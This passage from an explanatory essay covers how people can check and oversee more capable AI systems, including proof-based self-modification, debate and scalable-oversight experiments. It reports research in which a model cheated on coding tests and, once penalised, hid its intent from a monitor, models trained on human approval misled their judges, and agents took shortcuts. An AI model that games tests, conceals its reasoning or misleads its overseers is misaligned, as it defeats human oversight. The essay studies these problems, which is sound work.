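Simply letting an agent trust itself causes a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. Each day it does nothing because it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure of this, so nobody ever presses the button.

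In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced certainty with probability. They described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and showed that it comes to treat its future probabilities as generally more reliable than its current ones. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem concerns proof. However, the algorithm is far too slow to use and does not choose actions.

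A parent can also require the successor to submit a proof that each action is safe before taking it. Once the parent has checked a proof in T, it has proved for itself that the action is safe, so it doesn't need to trust the successor's proofs in general. But the parent then has to approve every action, so a slow parent holds up a fast successor. If the parent lets the successor act before the check is finished, the parent faces Wiener's problem.

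### Proof and testing

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, runs one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, its goal and any assumptions about its surroundings. If the search finds a proof that changing the code would serve the goal better than leaving it alone and continuing to search, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof search.

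For example, a machine that sorts lists slowly might prove that another method gives the same result in fewer steps for every possible list. If its axioms are correct, it could then adopt the new method without risk. A change to the proof search itself is harder to justify because the machine may need to rely on proofs it has not yet seen, which raises the problem from Löb's theorem again.

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead, because no axioms describe software and language models well enough to prove that a new set of instructions will help an agent fix more faults. Tests give much weaker assurance than proofs. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 tests chosen at random from the tasks it will do. It could still plausibly fail at 0.3 per cent of those tasks, or 3,000 in a million, because an agent with that failure rate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. The real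 risk may be higher if its later tasks are different, or if it can detect when it is being tested.

### Where checking is easier than producing

People can often check an answer they could not have found. To find a factor of 8051, someone could try the prime numbers in order and would succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. A quicker way is to notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Anyone who can multiply can check this answer in a minute, without knowing which method produced it.

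The gap is much greater for large numbers. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number. They spread the work over many machines, but a single processor core would have needed about 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the two factors and confirm the result in a fraction of a second.

Machine-checked proofs extend this advantage to much of mathematics. The part of Lean that accepts or rejects each step is small enough for experts to study closely, and other programmers have written independent versions of it. A mathematician who trusts it only has to check that the theorem and its definitions express what she meant, which is usually far less work than following a million-line proof. The Lean proofs that accompanied some of OpenAI's October manuscripts are therefore better evidence than the prose.

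Checking becomes harder when an error could be anywhere. Suppose a company asks a machine for a plan with 50 steps, and a reviewer judges each step correctly 99 per cent of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she has a 61 per cent chance of judging all 50 correctly. A deceptive machine could make a flaw much more likely to get past her by putting it where she was least likely to look. Computer code has the same problem, since a single bad line can hide a security hole and the reviewer therefore has to check every line.

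A plan can fail even when each step is sound. A company's plan to enter a new market, for example, may consist of sensible steps, but its success depends on how competitors respond. Trying the plan to test it would be slow and expensive, and the outcome might be as hard to interpret as that of economic advice to a government.

Contested judgements may have no agreed test. A machine might recommend closing two small hospitals to build a large one, because this would save more lives. Officials could check its estimate of the lives saved, but they would still have to weigh this against longer journeys for patients in remote villages, and well-informed officials could reasonably disagree. A more capable machine could give better arguments on both sides, but an official who found one of them persuasive still wouldn't know that it was right.

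### Experiments with weaker judges

One proposal for such cases is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. The three researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. If one system invents a quotation, for example, the other only has to point to the page where it should be.

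Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. People chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. But the debaters' main advantage was access to the story, and they could quote passages that a program verified. Judging such a debate is easier than judging a disagreement about an argument that nobody can look up.

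Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a harder kind of question by asking people with different prior beliefs to judge disputed factual claims about Covid-19. They compared debate with advice from a single AI system, and found that debate improved accuracy by up to about ten percentage points. The researchers needed claims with known answers to score the judges, so the experiment provides little evidence about disputes over values.

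In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play several games against one another, with one model as the overseer. In one game, the overseer had to find a flaw that the other model had hidden in code. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if each trusted system helped to oversee a slightly stronger one. When the strongest system was 400 rating points above the original overseer, the estimate was about 52 per cent for debate but only 10 per cent for the code game. These figures are rough because they come from curves fitted to simple games, but the difference between them is consistent with hidden flaws being harder to catch than bad arguments.

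A weaker judge does much better if it can see how the stronger system reached its answer. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable reasoning model for cheating on programming tasks, such as making tests pass without solving the problem. When GPT-4o saw only the model's actions, it caught about 60 per cent of the cheating. When it could also read the model's written reasoning, it caught about 95 per cent. Baker and colleagues then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down that it intended to, so the monitor missed most of the cheating.

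Training on human approval can have a similar effect. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that a model trained this way became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Its judges had only a few minutes per answer. The share of its wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and about 18 points for programming problems. The judges might have done better with more time, but people who supervise a fast machine usually don't have much time either.

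The nine Claude agents that outperformed two human researchers in April 2026 were working on the same problem, how to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels. Some looked for shortcuts. One agent noticed that the strong model's most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, and ignored the weaker model's labels. Anthropic's researchers caught this and disqualified the result. They could catch it because they had set the problem and knew what a genuine solution should involve. They might not know that for a problem only the machine understood.
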